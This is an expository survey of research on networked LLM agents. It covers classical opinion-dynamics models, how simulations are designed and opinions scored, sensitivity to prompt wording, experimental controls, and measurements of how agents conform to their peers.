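# Social networks of LLM agents: how peers and repeated interaction change their opinions and preferences

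## LLM agents in a network and the classical models of opinion change

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to write text in reply to text. Researchers can run many copies of one, give each copy a character and an opinion, and let the copies exchange messages over a network, much as people do on social media. Each running copy, with its own instructions and memory of the conversation, is an agent. Researchers study how the agents' opinions, choices and more lasting traits change when they see what other agents write and do. The field is young and falls between computer science and sociology.

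In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had twenty networked agents discuss one topic, such as veganism, remote work or Bitcoin. Each agent received a starting stance (for, neutral or against) and a persona, which here was only a self-confident or an open-minded character; other studies add age, politics, personality and tastes. Every agent wrote a statement of its view. It then received its own previous statement and the latest ones from its neighbours, the agents whose messages it could see, and wrote again. One such cycle is a round, and each experiment ran for eighty rounds. A language model that took no part in the discussion scored every statement from −3 (against) to 3 (for). These scores make it possible to tell whether the agents came to agree, what opinions they ended with, how long it took, and whose starting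 stance mattered.

Researchers put LLM agents in networks for two different reasons. One is to learn about people. Data on how opinions move through human groups are slow and expensive to collect, and Yazici and colleagues ask whether LLM agents could serve as a cheap and controllable substitute. The other is to learn about the agents themselves, because they will interact with one another whether or not anyone studies them. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, point to influence operations that mix LLM accounts with human ones, and to social platforms on which every account is an LLM. The purpose affects how one should read a finding. If the agents agree far too easily, that is a defect for someone using them to simulate an electorate, but useful information for someone about to release thousands of them onto a platform.

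For both purposes, researchers take their benchmarks from an older literature. From the 1950s onwards, psychologists, statisticians and political scientists wrote down simple rules for how a person adjusts an opinion after hearing others, and worked out how a group of people following those rules would behave. Four of these rules matter most for the work on LLM agents.

### Links, weights and centrality

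A network consists of agents (called nodes in the mathematical literature) and the links between them. The links here have a direction. A link from Ana to Ben means that Ben sees what Ana writes, but Ana may or may not see what Ben writes.

A link also has a weight. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that agent i gives to agent j. The shares of any one agent add up to 1, including wᵢᵢ, the share it keeps for its own present opinion. One can write all the weights as a square table, the weight matrix W, in which row i shows where agent i gets its opinion from. (Yazici and colleagues use the transposed convention, where the columns add up to 1. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

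Centrality measures how important an agent's position in the network is. There are many such measures, and the crudest counts an agent's readers. A better one also considers who the readers are, since one reader whom everybody follows adds more to an agent's centrality than several whom nobody follows. The oldest of the four rules makes this idea precise.

### DeGroot: averaging

The psychologist John French proposed a version of this rule in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974. An agent's next opinion is the weighted average of the opinions it sees, its own included:

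xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i in round t, expressed as a number, n is the number of agents, and the weights are row i of the matrix W, which is the same in every round. DeGroot was thinking of experts who want to merge their probability estimates. French instead wanted a way to measure an individual's social power over a group, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) recount in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*.

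In a line of three agents, A, B and C, the two end agents see only B, while B sees both. A gives equal weight to its own opinion and B's, so its row of weights is (0.5, 0.5, 0). B's row is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and C's is (0, 0.5, 0.5). If A starts at 1, fully in favour, and the other two start at 0, then after one round A is at 0.5 and B is at 0.25, while C is still at 0 because B was at 0 when the round began. After the second round the three opinions are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, and they are converging on 0.25. If B starts at 1 and the two ends start at 0, all three agents reach 0.5 after one round and stay there. The final level of support is therefore twice as high when the single supporter starts in the middle.

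In general, when averaging leads to consensus, the value on which the agents settle is a centrality-weighted average of their initial opinions:

consensus = p₁x₁(0) + p₂x₂(0) + … + pₙxₙ(0)

The numbers p₁ to pₙ are the agents' centralities, which are the same as French's social power. They add up to 1, and each satisfies pⱼ = p₁w₁ⱼ + p₂w₂ⱼ + … + pₙwₙⱼ. An agent's centrality is therefore the attention it receives from all its readers, including itself, weighted by each reader's own centrality. In the line, the centralities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Proskurnikov and Tempo give a nearly identical example in which B splits its attention into equal thirds. Because B gives less weight to its own opinion, its centrality drops to 3/7 and that of each end rises to 2/7.

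How fast the agents agree depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvector of W is a pattern of opinions that averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the line, the pattern (1, 0, −1), with the two ends on opposite sides of the middle, becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5) after one round, so its eigenvalue is 0.5. Full agreement, (1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue 1, since averaging identical opinions changes nothing. The other eigenvectors are patterns of disagreement, and the slowest to fade is the one whose eigenvalue is the second largest in absolute value, usually written λ₂. In the line λ₂ is 0.5, so when A alone starts at 1, the gap between A and C halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The third eigenvalue is 0, and when B alone starts at 1, all the disagreement is of this third kind, so it vanishes after one round.

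Disagreement halves in roughly ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is one round for λ₂ = 0.5, between six and seven for 0.9, and about 69 for 0.99. Yazici and colleagues note that λ₂ generally falls as a network gains links. The DeGroot rule therefore predicts both where a group's opinions end up and how quickly they get there, and a real group could match either prediction without matching the other.

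Averaging nearly always ends in consensus. It is enough that every agent keeps some weight on its own opinion and that at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through a chain of links. Without these conditions, consensus can fail. Two agents who each put their whole weight on the other will swap opinions forever. Two groups with no links between them will each reach their own agreement. And if two agents give weight only to themselves, they never move, and anyone who listens to both ends up somewhere in between. Leaving such cases aside, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Models of Social Influence* that the early averaging models lead to consensus in any network that does not fall into disconnected pieces.

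This result is strange for a theory of society, because field studies kept finding divided communities. The psychologist Robert Abelson, who had studied a continuous-time version of the rule, noticed the problem in 1964 and wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce such divisions. Each of the remaining three rules is a kind of answer to his question.

### Friedkin–Johnsen: averaging with a pull to the start

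Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer was that people do not let go of their initial opinions. Their rule mixes the DeGroot average with a constant pull back to where the agent began:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

The new symbol sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is agent i's stubbornness, the weight it keeps on its initial opinion in every round. An agent with sᵢ = 0 follows the DeGroot model, and one with sᵢ = 1 never changes its opinion. A large self-weight wᵢᵢ has a different effect, because it puts weight on the agent's current opinion and so only slows its change.

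If A, B and C each have a stubbornness of 0.5 and start again at 1, 0 and 0, they settle at about 0.71, 0.13 and 0.04. The predicted outcome is lasting disagreement over a narrower range than at the start, with each final opinion a weighted average of the initial ones. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third agent listens to nobody, so under plain DeGroot averaging with the same weights all four would have finished at 75. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule can still produce consensus, but usually only if the agents with some stubbornness agreed at the start.

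Positions that harden over time can have a similar effect, but only if they harden quickly enough. Hegselmann and Krause consider two agents. The first never changes its opinion, and the second gives less weight to the first agent's opinion each round. If that weight shrinks as 1/t, where t is the round number, the two still agree in the end, but if it shrinks as 1/t², the second agent only gets halfway to the first agent's opinion.

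### Bounded confidence: ignoring those too far away

Hegselmann and Krause's own answer to Abelson is that people disregard opinions too distant from theirs. In their model an agent looks at everyone's opinion, discards those that differ from its own by more than a fixed amount ε, the confidence level, and moves to the plain average of the rest:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

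The agent always includes its own opinion in the average. The effective network changes as opinions change, so most of the convenient mathematics of the DeGroot rule no longer applies. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published a related model in which agents meet in pairs. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), a survey of the field, treats the two proposals as independent.

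The predictions of bounded confidence depend on ε. Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 simulated agents random opinions between 0 and 1, then ran the rule from that same start with three values of ε. With ε = 0.01 the agents settled into 38 separate opinions, with ε = 0.15 they formed two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they all agreed. Each run took fewer than fifteen rounds.

The two camps form even though no agent in the model dislikes another. Agents at the extremes have others with similar opinions on only one side, so they move inwards. There they form dense clusters with other agents, and these clusters pull in agents from the sparser regions nearby, including some from the middle. Eventually a gap wider than ε opens in the centre. The two sides then stop influencing each other, and under this rule the gap never closes.

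Probine and colleagues use a softer version in recent work on LLMs. They multiply the weight between two agents by exp(−γ|xᵢ − xⱼ|), then rescale the weights so that each agent's still add up to 1. Here γ sets the strength of homophily, the tendency to listen more to similar agents, and when γ = 0, the rule reduces to DeGroot's. For Abelson's continuous-time model, Proskurnikov and Tempo report that a connected group still reaches consensus if influence varies smoothly with the two agents' opinions and never falls to zero. By that reasoning, mild homophily delays agreement but doesn't prevent it, which would take a real cut-off.

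### Axelrod: copying from those who are already similar

People pick up more from each other than opinions on a scale. In a 1995 working paper, the political scientist Robert Axelrod represented culture as a list of features, such as language, religion or style of dress, each of which takes one of several unordered values he called "traits". There is no halfway point between two religions, so agents copy traits instead of averaging them.

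The agents sit on a square grid and interact only with the neighbours to their north, south, east and west. At each step the program picks an agent at random and then one of its neighbours. As Flache and Macy describe the rule in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, the two interact with a probability equal to their overlap, the proportion of features on which they already match, and if they interact, the first agent copies the neighbour's value on a randomly chosen feature where they differ. Two agents who share three features out of five interact 60% of the time, and after one interaction they share four. Two who share nothing never interact. Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, an online analysis of the rule, shows that every run eventually reaches such a state.

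The prediction is that near neighbours come to agree while differences survive between regions. More differences survive when neighbours are less likely to have something in common at the start. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) reports the average number of distinct regions left on a ten-by-ten grid with five features. It was 1.0 when each feature had five possible values, 3.2 with ten values and 20.0 with fifteen. With five values per feature, the chance that two random neighbours share nothing at the start is about 33%. With fifteen it is about 71%, so many neighbours cannot influence each other at first. Adding features reduces the number of regions because each feature is another chance of a match. With ten features of fifteen values, the average falls to 1.4.

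Small random changes can remove most of this diversity. When Flache and Macy, following earlier work by Konstantin Klemm and colleagues, let a feature change at random with a probability of one in a thousand, the average number of regions fell from about 20 to 1.55. An occasional random change gives two neighbours who had nothing in common a shared feature, and they can then copy each other until they are alike. Flache and Macy report two changes to the rule that can make diversity robust to such noise. One requires neighbours to share more than a minimal part of their culture before they can influence each other. The other lets several neighbours influence an agent at once, so that a lone deviant can no longer win its neighbours over one at a time. A network of LLM agents is likely to have this kind of noise without anyone adding it, because their replies usually vary from one run to the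 next even when the prompt is the same. Researchers have since run Axelrod's set-up with language models choosing what to copy.

### When a language model replaces the rule

In all four models, the researcher writes the rule for how opinions change, and the group's behaviour follows from it, but nobody writes such a rule for LLM agents. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, see this as the main attraction because an agent can respond to its situation without explicit instructions for every case and can communicate in language that other agents understand. An agent in the twenty-agent network reads some paragraphs and writes another, which someone then converts into a numerical opinion score.

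As a result, several assumptions of the classical models become uncertain. In those models, a weight of 0.25 is a coefficient in the update rule. Yazici and colleagues instead state the weights in the agents' instructions, and whether an agent follows them has to be tested. Two neighbours with the same score may also offer very different arguments, and one may be much more persuasive. Finally, all three numerical rules average opinions, so no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent at the start, whereas a language model can read five mildly favourable posts and write a very favourable one.

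The other big change is that the model brings views of its own. An agent in a DeGroot network has no opinion except the one the researcher assigns. An LLM has been through training, and on many topics it leans one way whatever its persona. Probine and colleagues represent this built-in leaning by one more term in the Friedkin–Johnsen rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = a[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + s xᵢ(0) + c b

Here b is the opinion the model leans towards on the topic, c is the strength of that pull, s is stubbornness as before, a is the weight on the social average, and a, s and c add up to 1. Including the term for this pull is mathematically equivalent to adding an extra agent to the network that all the others read and whose opinion stays fixed at b.

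If the three agents in a line again start at 1, 0 and 0, with no stubbornness, a leaning of b = 0.8 and a pull of only c = 0.1, they agree to within a thousandth after ten rounds, at about 0.61. But they are still moving, and they stop at 0.8. They would also stop there if all three had started at 0, if B had been the supporter, or if the network had had a different shape. With no stubbornness to preserve the starting opinions, any pull, however weak, eventually erases them, and centrality then doesn't affect where the group ends up. The agents agree well before they stop drifting, so an experimenter who saw only the first few rounds could easily mistake the agreement for ordinary social influence and miss the drift. Several groups, including Probine and colleagues, have fitted rules of this kind to the scored conversations of LLM agents to estimate how large the pull is.

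## How a simulation runs and how opinions are measured

The classical rules take and return numbers, but a simulation with LLM agents has to convert numbers to text and then back to numbers. The researcher's choices at every step can change the result.

### One round, step by step

In Probine and colleagues' simulation, each agent first receives one of five stances, from −1 to 1, and a template turns the number into a sentence. For example, an agent at −0.5 on climate change is described as a social media user who is sceptical that human activities cause climate change. Other researchers add a fuller persona at this point. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) takes its personas from a crowd-sourced collection of short character descriptions.

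The program then picks an agent at random to post next and draws up to ten earlier posts, also at random, from that agent's neighbours. It builds a prompt from the agent's stance, those posts, style instructions (no emojis, no hashtags) and the reasons the agent gave for its own recent posts. The model replies first with a short private justification and then with a public post based on it. Its instructions are to give new arguments in the justification instead of old ones. The program adds the justification to the agent's memory, which keeps only recent entries, and makes the post available to the agents that can see this agent's posts.

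The posts are scored afterwards. Probine and colleagues divide the simulated time into steps, which serve as rounds, and score the last post each agent wrote in each step. An agent that wrote nothing keeps its previous score, so the data don't distinguish a silent agent from one that posted again without changing its opinion.

### Choices in the design

Probine and colleagues let agents post one at a time, whereas Ju and colleagues update all of them at once, as most classical models do. Updating all agents at once is faster because they can run in parallel, but the order of updates can change the outcome. The two DeGroot agents who swap opinions forever do so only because they update at the same time. If they take turns, the first copies the second and they agree after one step.

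It is also unclear how much time a round represents. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) worked through what would happen if one used LLM agents to rebuild a standard model of how new products spread. One step of the original model often represents a year, but a conversation takes minutes, and it is hard to say how a ten-turn chat could represent a year of changing one's mind. The same problem affects any claim that LLM agents reach agreement faster or more slowly than people do.

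Agents can see their neighbours' full posts, a summary of them or only a count, such as "ten others chose A". Full posts allow a good argument to persuade an agent, but they are long. The version of Llama 2 that Ju and colleagues used could read only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which limited how many neighbours an agent could have. Counts are short and exact. However, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical review of such simulations, argues that a model reading a count is doing a single-agent task, since the ten others need not exist. Zeng and colleagues add that if agents decide by the number of neighbours who have adopted a product, the conversations are redundant and the simulation is a rule-based model again. Counts are suitable for studying how the counts shown on real platforms affect people, but they can't show how agents persuade one another.

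The last big choice is whether to repeat the assigned stance in every prompt. Probine and colleagues do, and they acknowledge that their estimates of social influence and built-in leaning may depend on it. An agent that barely changes its opinion under this design may just be following the repeated instruction. Without the repetition, the stance may have less effect as more text accumulates. Zeng and colleagues see a conflict between wanting agents to stay in character and wanting them to change with experience. Anyone claiming that agents are stubborn should probably run the simulation both with and without the repetition.

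Some prompts also tell agents how to react to others. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a fake-news simulation whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. If these agents keep their beliefs, the experiment has mostly measured how well the model follows instructions.

### Where an agent's opinion is stored

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. (These are also called weights, but they are unrelated to the weights wᵢⱼ between agents.) The parameters normally stay the same throughout a simulation, and all the agents may share them. Each agent is distinguished by its text, which consists of its persona, its stance, the posts it has received and any memory the program keeps for it. The model reads this text afresh each time it replies. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the model has no lasting memory of its own, so without an added memory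 system, a conversation in one round may have no effect on the next. Deleting an agent's memory returns it to its starting state, and copying all of its text to another instance also transfers its opinion.

A changed preference is a change in how the model answers the same question when its context includes text from the interaction. The interaction does not change the model's weights, so whether the new preference lasts depends on what the program keeps in the context.

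The model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so one answer is weak evidence of a preference. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, make the same point about people, whose recorded answer to a survey question is one draw from the answers they might have given. Suppose an agent answers "for" 60% of the time and "against" 40% of the time, both before and after a discussion. If the researcher asks once before and once after, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although nothing has changed. Asking many times solves this. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero also makes answers repeatable, but it would hide a real shift from 60% to 90% "for", because "for" is the likelier answer in both cases.

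### Turning text into a number

The simplest way to measure an agent's opinion is to ask the agent to rate it. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether such ratings predict what agents say in conversation. They asked each agent alone to rate its preference on a topic from 1 to 5, then paired agents to discuss the topic and had another model rate from 1 to 5 how much the two agreed at the end. As expected, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same preference to 1.90 for pairs four points apart. But among pairs with the same preference, agreement was 4.8 when both agents liked the topic and only 2.6 when both disliked it.

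So an agent's self-rating can be a poor guide to how it behaves in conversation. Some of the gap may come from the judge, which could have mistaken shared hostility to a topic for disagreement between the speakers. Self-rating may also influence what the agent writes next if the question and answer stay in its memory, so the program should keep them out.

A second model can score the text that neighbours read, as Mooney and colleagues did for the conversations and Yazici and colleagues did for their statements. However, this judge can misread the text and may have its own leaning on the topic. Ju and colleagues tested this kind of scoring by turning numbers into phrases such as "slightly in favor of", having the model write an opinion to match, and then having it convert the opinion back to a number. The result was reasonably close to the original except near neutral, where errors are a problem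 for a study of whether agents become more moderate.

Embedding similarity does without a judge's verdict. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher writes one text for the topic and one against it, and compares each post with both:

z = sim(post, pro text) − sim(post, anti text)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A post with similarity 0.7 to the pro text and 0.4 to the anti text gets z = 0.3. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Its main weakness is that ordinary embeddings reflect a text's topic more than its stance, so a claim and its negation can have very similar embeddings. Probine and colleagues used an embedding model trained to separate stances and checked its scores against their own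 ratings of 100 posts about climate change. The scores correlated moderately with the ratings. They identified strongly agreeing posts well but were noisier for sceptical ones.

Rewording the pro and anti texts mostly stretched or shrank the scale, so a z of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. An error that affects one side more than the other is more serious. If sceptical posts tend to score too close to the middle, for example, the average will lean towards agreement even though no agent has changed its mind. Probine and colleagues accept that the built-in leaning they estimate may partly reflect how they measure stance. Scoring a sample of posts with two methods, and having people rate the same posts, would show how much of a result depends on the scorer.

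### Sensitivity to wording

Ju and colleagues found early on that small changes in a prompt can ruin a simulation. Their agents discussed free markets and planned economies. At each step, the researchers gave the agents opinions produced by the bounded-confidence rule, let them read and write, and compared their scored opinions with the ones the rule produced next. With twenty Llama 2 agents who could all see one another, the scored opinion fell on the wrong side in 11.8% of cases.

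They then changed only the scoring prompt, asking the model whether a post's direction was 1 or −1 instead of asking whether it was 1 and telling it to choose −1 if not. Errors rose to 44.0%. When they asked directly for a score from −5 to 5, instead of for the direction and then the strength, errors reached 49.3%. The effect varied a lot with the setting, and in one sparser network the first change added only about three percentage points. With Llama 3, just removing line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts cut the average distance from the rule's prediction from 2.1 to 1.2 on an eleven-point scale.

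The two changes to the scoring prompt did not alter the instructions for writing posts, so the failure was in the measurement. In a simulation that runs by itself, scoring errors could also change the agents' behaviour. For example, if agents read only posts by agents with similar scores, a wrong score changes whose posts they see.

Later work shows that wording can change what agents do as well as how a model scores them. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They gave agents the same strategic persona in different formats. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was in plain prose and 23.0% when it was a descriptive list. The largest gap between formats was 77.7 percentage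 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Interaction between agents can magnify or reduce the effect of wording. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against opponents that followed fixed strategies, far less than when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. With DeepSeek, interaction made the effect smaller. Ye and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents for fifteen rounds, with personas written either as prose or as bullet points. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2 agents took the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but picked the same post to respond to only 55.1% of the time. With prose, they also responded more often to agents with different views. Because the agents' stances were fixed, the experiment shows how format affects who interacts with whom, but not how it affects changes of opinion.

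Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, that researchers should check robustness for each claim and each model. The spread from 7.7 to 77.7 points supports their argument, since a check on DeepSeek alone would have wrongly suggested that the other models were robust too.

### Controls

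An agent's opinion may move during a simulation for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. The model may have a built-in leaning, its answers vary at random, and writing about a topic at length may shift what it writes next. A sound study needs a comparison to account for each of these causes.

The most basic control is an independent baseline, in which the same agents answer the same questions without seeing any peer. It measures the model's opinions before any influence and how much they vary by chance. Measuring how opinions change over many rounds without peers requires agents that write for just as long but read only their own earlier text. Fitting a rule without a social term to an ordinary simulation, as Probine and colleagues also do, is a weaker substitute, because those agents had read their neighbours' posts.

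To test a claim about the network, the researcher can also shuffle the neighbours, so that agents read as many posts as before but from random members of the population. If the result survives the shuffle, the particular links did not cause it. Matching how much agents read across conditions helps the researcher avoid mistaking an effect of reading more for an effect of hearing from more people. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that feeds made agents' wording more alike, but that spreading the messages over several sources gave no reliable advantage once exposure was matched.

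Finally, the study should use several models and neutral prompts. The 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements: varied personas, real interaction, lasting memory, minimal steering, agents unaware of the hypothesis, and comparison with human data. Only 14 simulations met all six, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. In 50.6% of the prompts, constraints predetermined the outcome. Six recent models that were shown the instructions correctly identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases.

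The recognition figure is harder to interpret than the steering figure, because a model that can name an experiment when asked does not necessarily behave differently as a result. Still, when the reviewers repeated five published experiments under their stricter rules, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed, so the design faults do seem to matter.

### Why agents that have talked are not independent samples

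Statistical tests usually assume that observations are independent. Thirty agents that have never interacted may come close to meeting this assumption, but once they have read one another's posts, an unusual remark in the first round can influence the final opinions of all thirty. In this respect, a run with thirty agents is more like one observation than thirty independent ones.

Similarity among agents in the same run reduces the effective sample size, which is the total number of agents divided by the design effect. The design effect equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents in a run and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents in different runs. If twenty agents always reach complete agreement, but on a different opinion in each run, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 20, so the twenty agents in each run count as one observation.

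*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether interaction also changes agents on matters they never discussed. Each run had eight copies of one Qwen3 model with identical instructions. Four copies received one private briefing on how to divide a budget and four received another. The budget was a community grant in one scenario and money to help a company's workforce adapt to AI in the other. The copies then talked in pairs within their own group of four for thirty rounds. Before and after these conversations, every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up how far each copy's scores moved on the five personality factors.

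Copies that talked moved by an average of 1.68 points in the grant scenario and 1.63 in the workforce scenario, over eight runs of each. Copies with the same briefings but no discussion moved by 0.76 and 0.71, over five runs of each. The differences, 0.917 and 0.912, are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039), but amount to only about 0.18 points per factor on a five-point scale. In each of five other models, with three runs per condition, the copies that talked also moved more on average across the two scenarios.

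A further control weakens the case that conversation caused the change. Zheng and colleagues had copies with the same briefings write privately for thirty rounds, without a partner but with the same number of calls to the model. These copies moved by 1.45 and 1.43 points, so solitary writing reproduced about three quarters of the difference. The remaining 0.23 and 0.20 points were not statistically significant. The experiment gives good evidence that thirty rounds of activity change an agent's answers on unrelated matters, but only weak evidence that partners add to the change.

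The estimates of how much agents' questionnaire answers depend on one another are also rough, because they come from so few runs. The highest design effect was 1.91, which would reduce 40 agents to an effective sample of 21, but it came from copies that had not talked to each other. Among copies that had talked, the design effect was 1.00 in one scenario and 1.24 in the other. The agents were under no pressure to agree on the questionnaire, so the dependence could be much larger on the topic they discussed.

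Zheng and colleagues are nevertheless right to treat the whole run as the unit of analysis, because agents that influence one another are not independent observations, whatever correlation one sample shows. This doesn't change the averages, but their uncertainty has to be estimated from differences between runs, which makes studies with few runs look much weaker. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so an exact two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Adding more agents to each run does not lower that minimum.

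## How one agent responds to its neighbours

Under the DeGroot rule, an agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours even if only one of them disagrees with it. Many experiments with LLM agents allow only two answers, so an agent either switches or stays. Researchers measure how the probability of switching rises with the share of neighbours that give the other answer. The shape of the resulting curve largely determines what a group of agents will do.

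### The peer-pressure curve

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured this curve for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question, the answer the model had supposedly given before, and the percentages of its ten peers who agreed and disagreed with that answer. The model then gave a one-word final answer. The researchers made up the previous answer, the peers and the percentages. They raised the share of peers who disagreed from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated every combination at least 30 times to see how often the model changed its answer.

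The 45 questions covered green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. For each topic, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions, which psychologists often rank from most to least stable. They asked about each of these five in moral, economic and national terms.

The curves were S-shaped. A few dissenting peers had little effect, then the switching rate climbed steeply over a narrow range of disagreement and levelled off. The threshold is the level of disagreement at which the model switches half the time. For green energy, averaged over the three wordings, the thresholds were:

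| The question is about | Yes to no | No to yes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |

An agent that simply followed the majority would have a threshold of 50% everywhere. Gemini needed a larger majority than that in every row. For values and opinions, it took a larger majority to switch Gemini from "yes" to "no" than from "no" to "yes". The reverse was true for attitudes and intentions, and only beliefs were about equally easy to change in both directions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert relate this asymmetry to human psychology, including the tendency to give negative information more weight.

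The wording of the questions may explain much of the asymmetry. The moral and economic questions about attitudes asked whether the model felt positive about green energy *because* it was morally right or financially beneficial. Someone who likes green energy for another reason should answer "no" to both, and both thresholds from no to yes were 95%. The national version asked only about positive feelings towards the benefits for the nation, and its thresholds were nearly symmetrical, at 67% and 72%. For intentions too, the asymmetry appeared when the question included a reason, but was slightly reversed when the question asked only about supporting national policies. For values and opinions, a built-in leaning towards green energy would be enough to make "yes" the easier answer to adopt.

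Mehdizadeh and Hilbert repeated the economic questions about green energy with GPT-4o-mini. It switched its answer when only 40–50% of its peers disagreed, so a minority was sometimes enough. The asymmetry reappeared. Attitudes were again among the hardest to move from no to yes, and values were the hardest to move from yes to no. The threshold depended more on the model than on the topic, so one model's threshold is a poor guide to another's. Gemini's average threshold for giving up a "yes" was 74% on green energy, 70% on responsible AI and 64% on vaccination.

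### Information, deference and imitation

The curve shows how often an agent switches but not why. An agent may treat its neighbours' answers and arguments as information about which answer is right. It may also defer, adopting an answer because of who holds it or how many do, whether or not that makes the answer more likely to be right. Or it may imitate the text in its prompt, because language models tend to repeat what they have just read.

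An agent can have a threshold for switching answers even if it treats its neighbours' answers only as evidence. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question and thinks that each neighbour is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The odds in favour of its answer start at 4 to 1 and are divided by 1.5 for each neighbour who disagrees. The agent should keep its answer after three dissenters, when the odds are about 1.2 to 1, but switch after a fourth, when they fall to about 0.8 to 1. So an agent that gives way to a majority is not necessarily making a mistake. But if the neighbours are copies of the same model, they tend to make the same errors, so a fourth dissenter provides much less evidence than it would if their answers were independent.

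A researcher can separate deference from information by keeping the answers and arguments the same and changing only the description of the speaker. To test for imitation, the researcher can leave the repeated answers in the prompt but tell the agent that a die chose them, or describe the same majority without repeating its answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used the second method. They told the model that a percentage of peers "answered the opposite" without giving that answer, so the model cannot have switched by copying a repeated word.

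Their experiment is less helpful for telling whether a model treats its peers' answers as information or defers to them, because the prompt included nothing about what the peers knew. But other people's answers are poor evidence about one's own feelings, so Gemini seemed to be deferring when it stopped reporting a positive feeling at 63% disagreement. However, a model with no settled feelings on the matter may have taken the percentages as a hint about the expected answer.

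Experiments that vary who is speaking give better evidence of deference. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found that agents conformed more to peers who shared their persona, across several models and group sizes. When a shared persona is no evidence that a peer is right, the information in the peer's answer can't explain the extra conformity.

The distinction is harder to test on subjective questions. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *BASIL*, which studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its human user. They point out that existing methods either only record that the model changed its answer or need a correct answer to judge the change against. Several experiments on peer influence avoid this difficulty by using questions with correct answers.

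### Rapport, confidence and training

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), later published as *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, introduced KAIROS, a benchmark in which a model takes a quiz alongside simulated peers. The model first answers each question alone several times, which gives a baseline and a measure of confidence. The more its answers vary, the lower its confidence is taken to be. The program then writes peer answers that support or oppose the model's own, and shows the model a history of earlier rounds in which these peers agreed with it anywhere from never to always. The paper calls this record of agreement rapport.

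They keep track of two rates. Resistance, R, is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps, and utility, U, is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. If the model alone is right on a share p of the questions, then

accuracy with peers = pR + (1 − p)U

For example, a model with p = 0.6, R = 0.7 and U = 0.3 would fall from 60% to 54%. The models in the study also lost accuracy overall, because peer influence changed more of their answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

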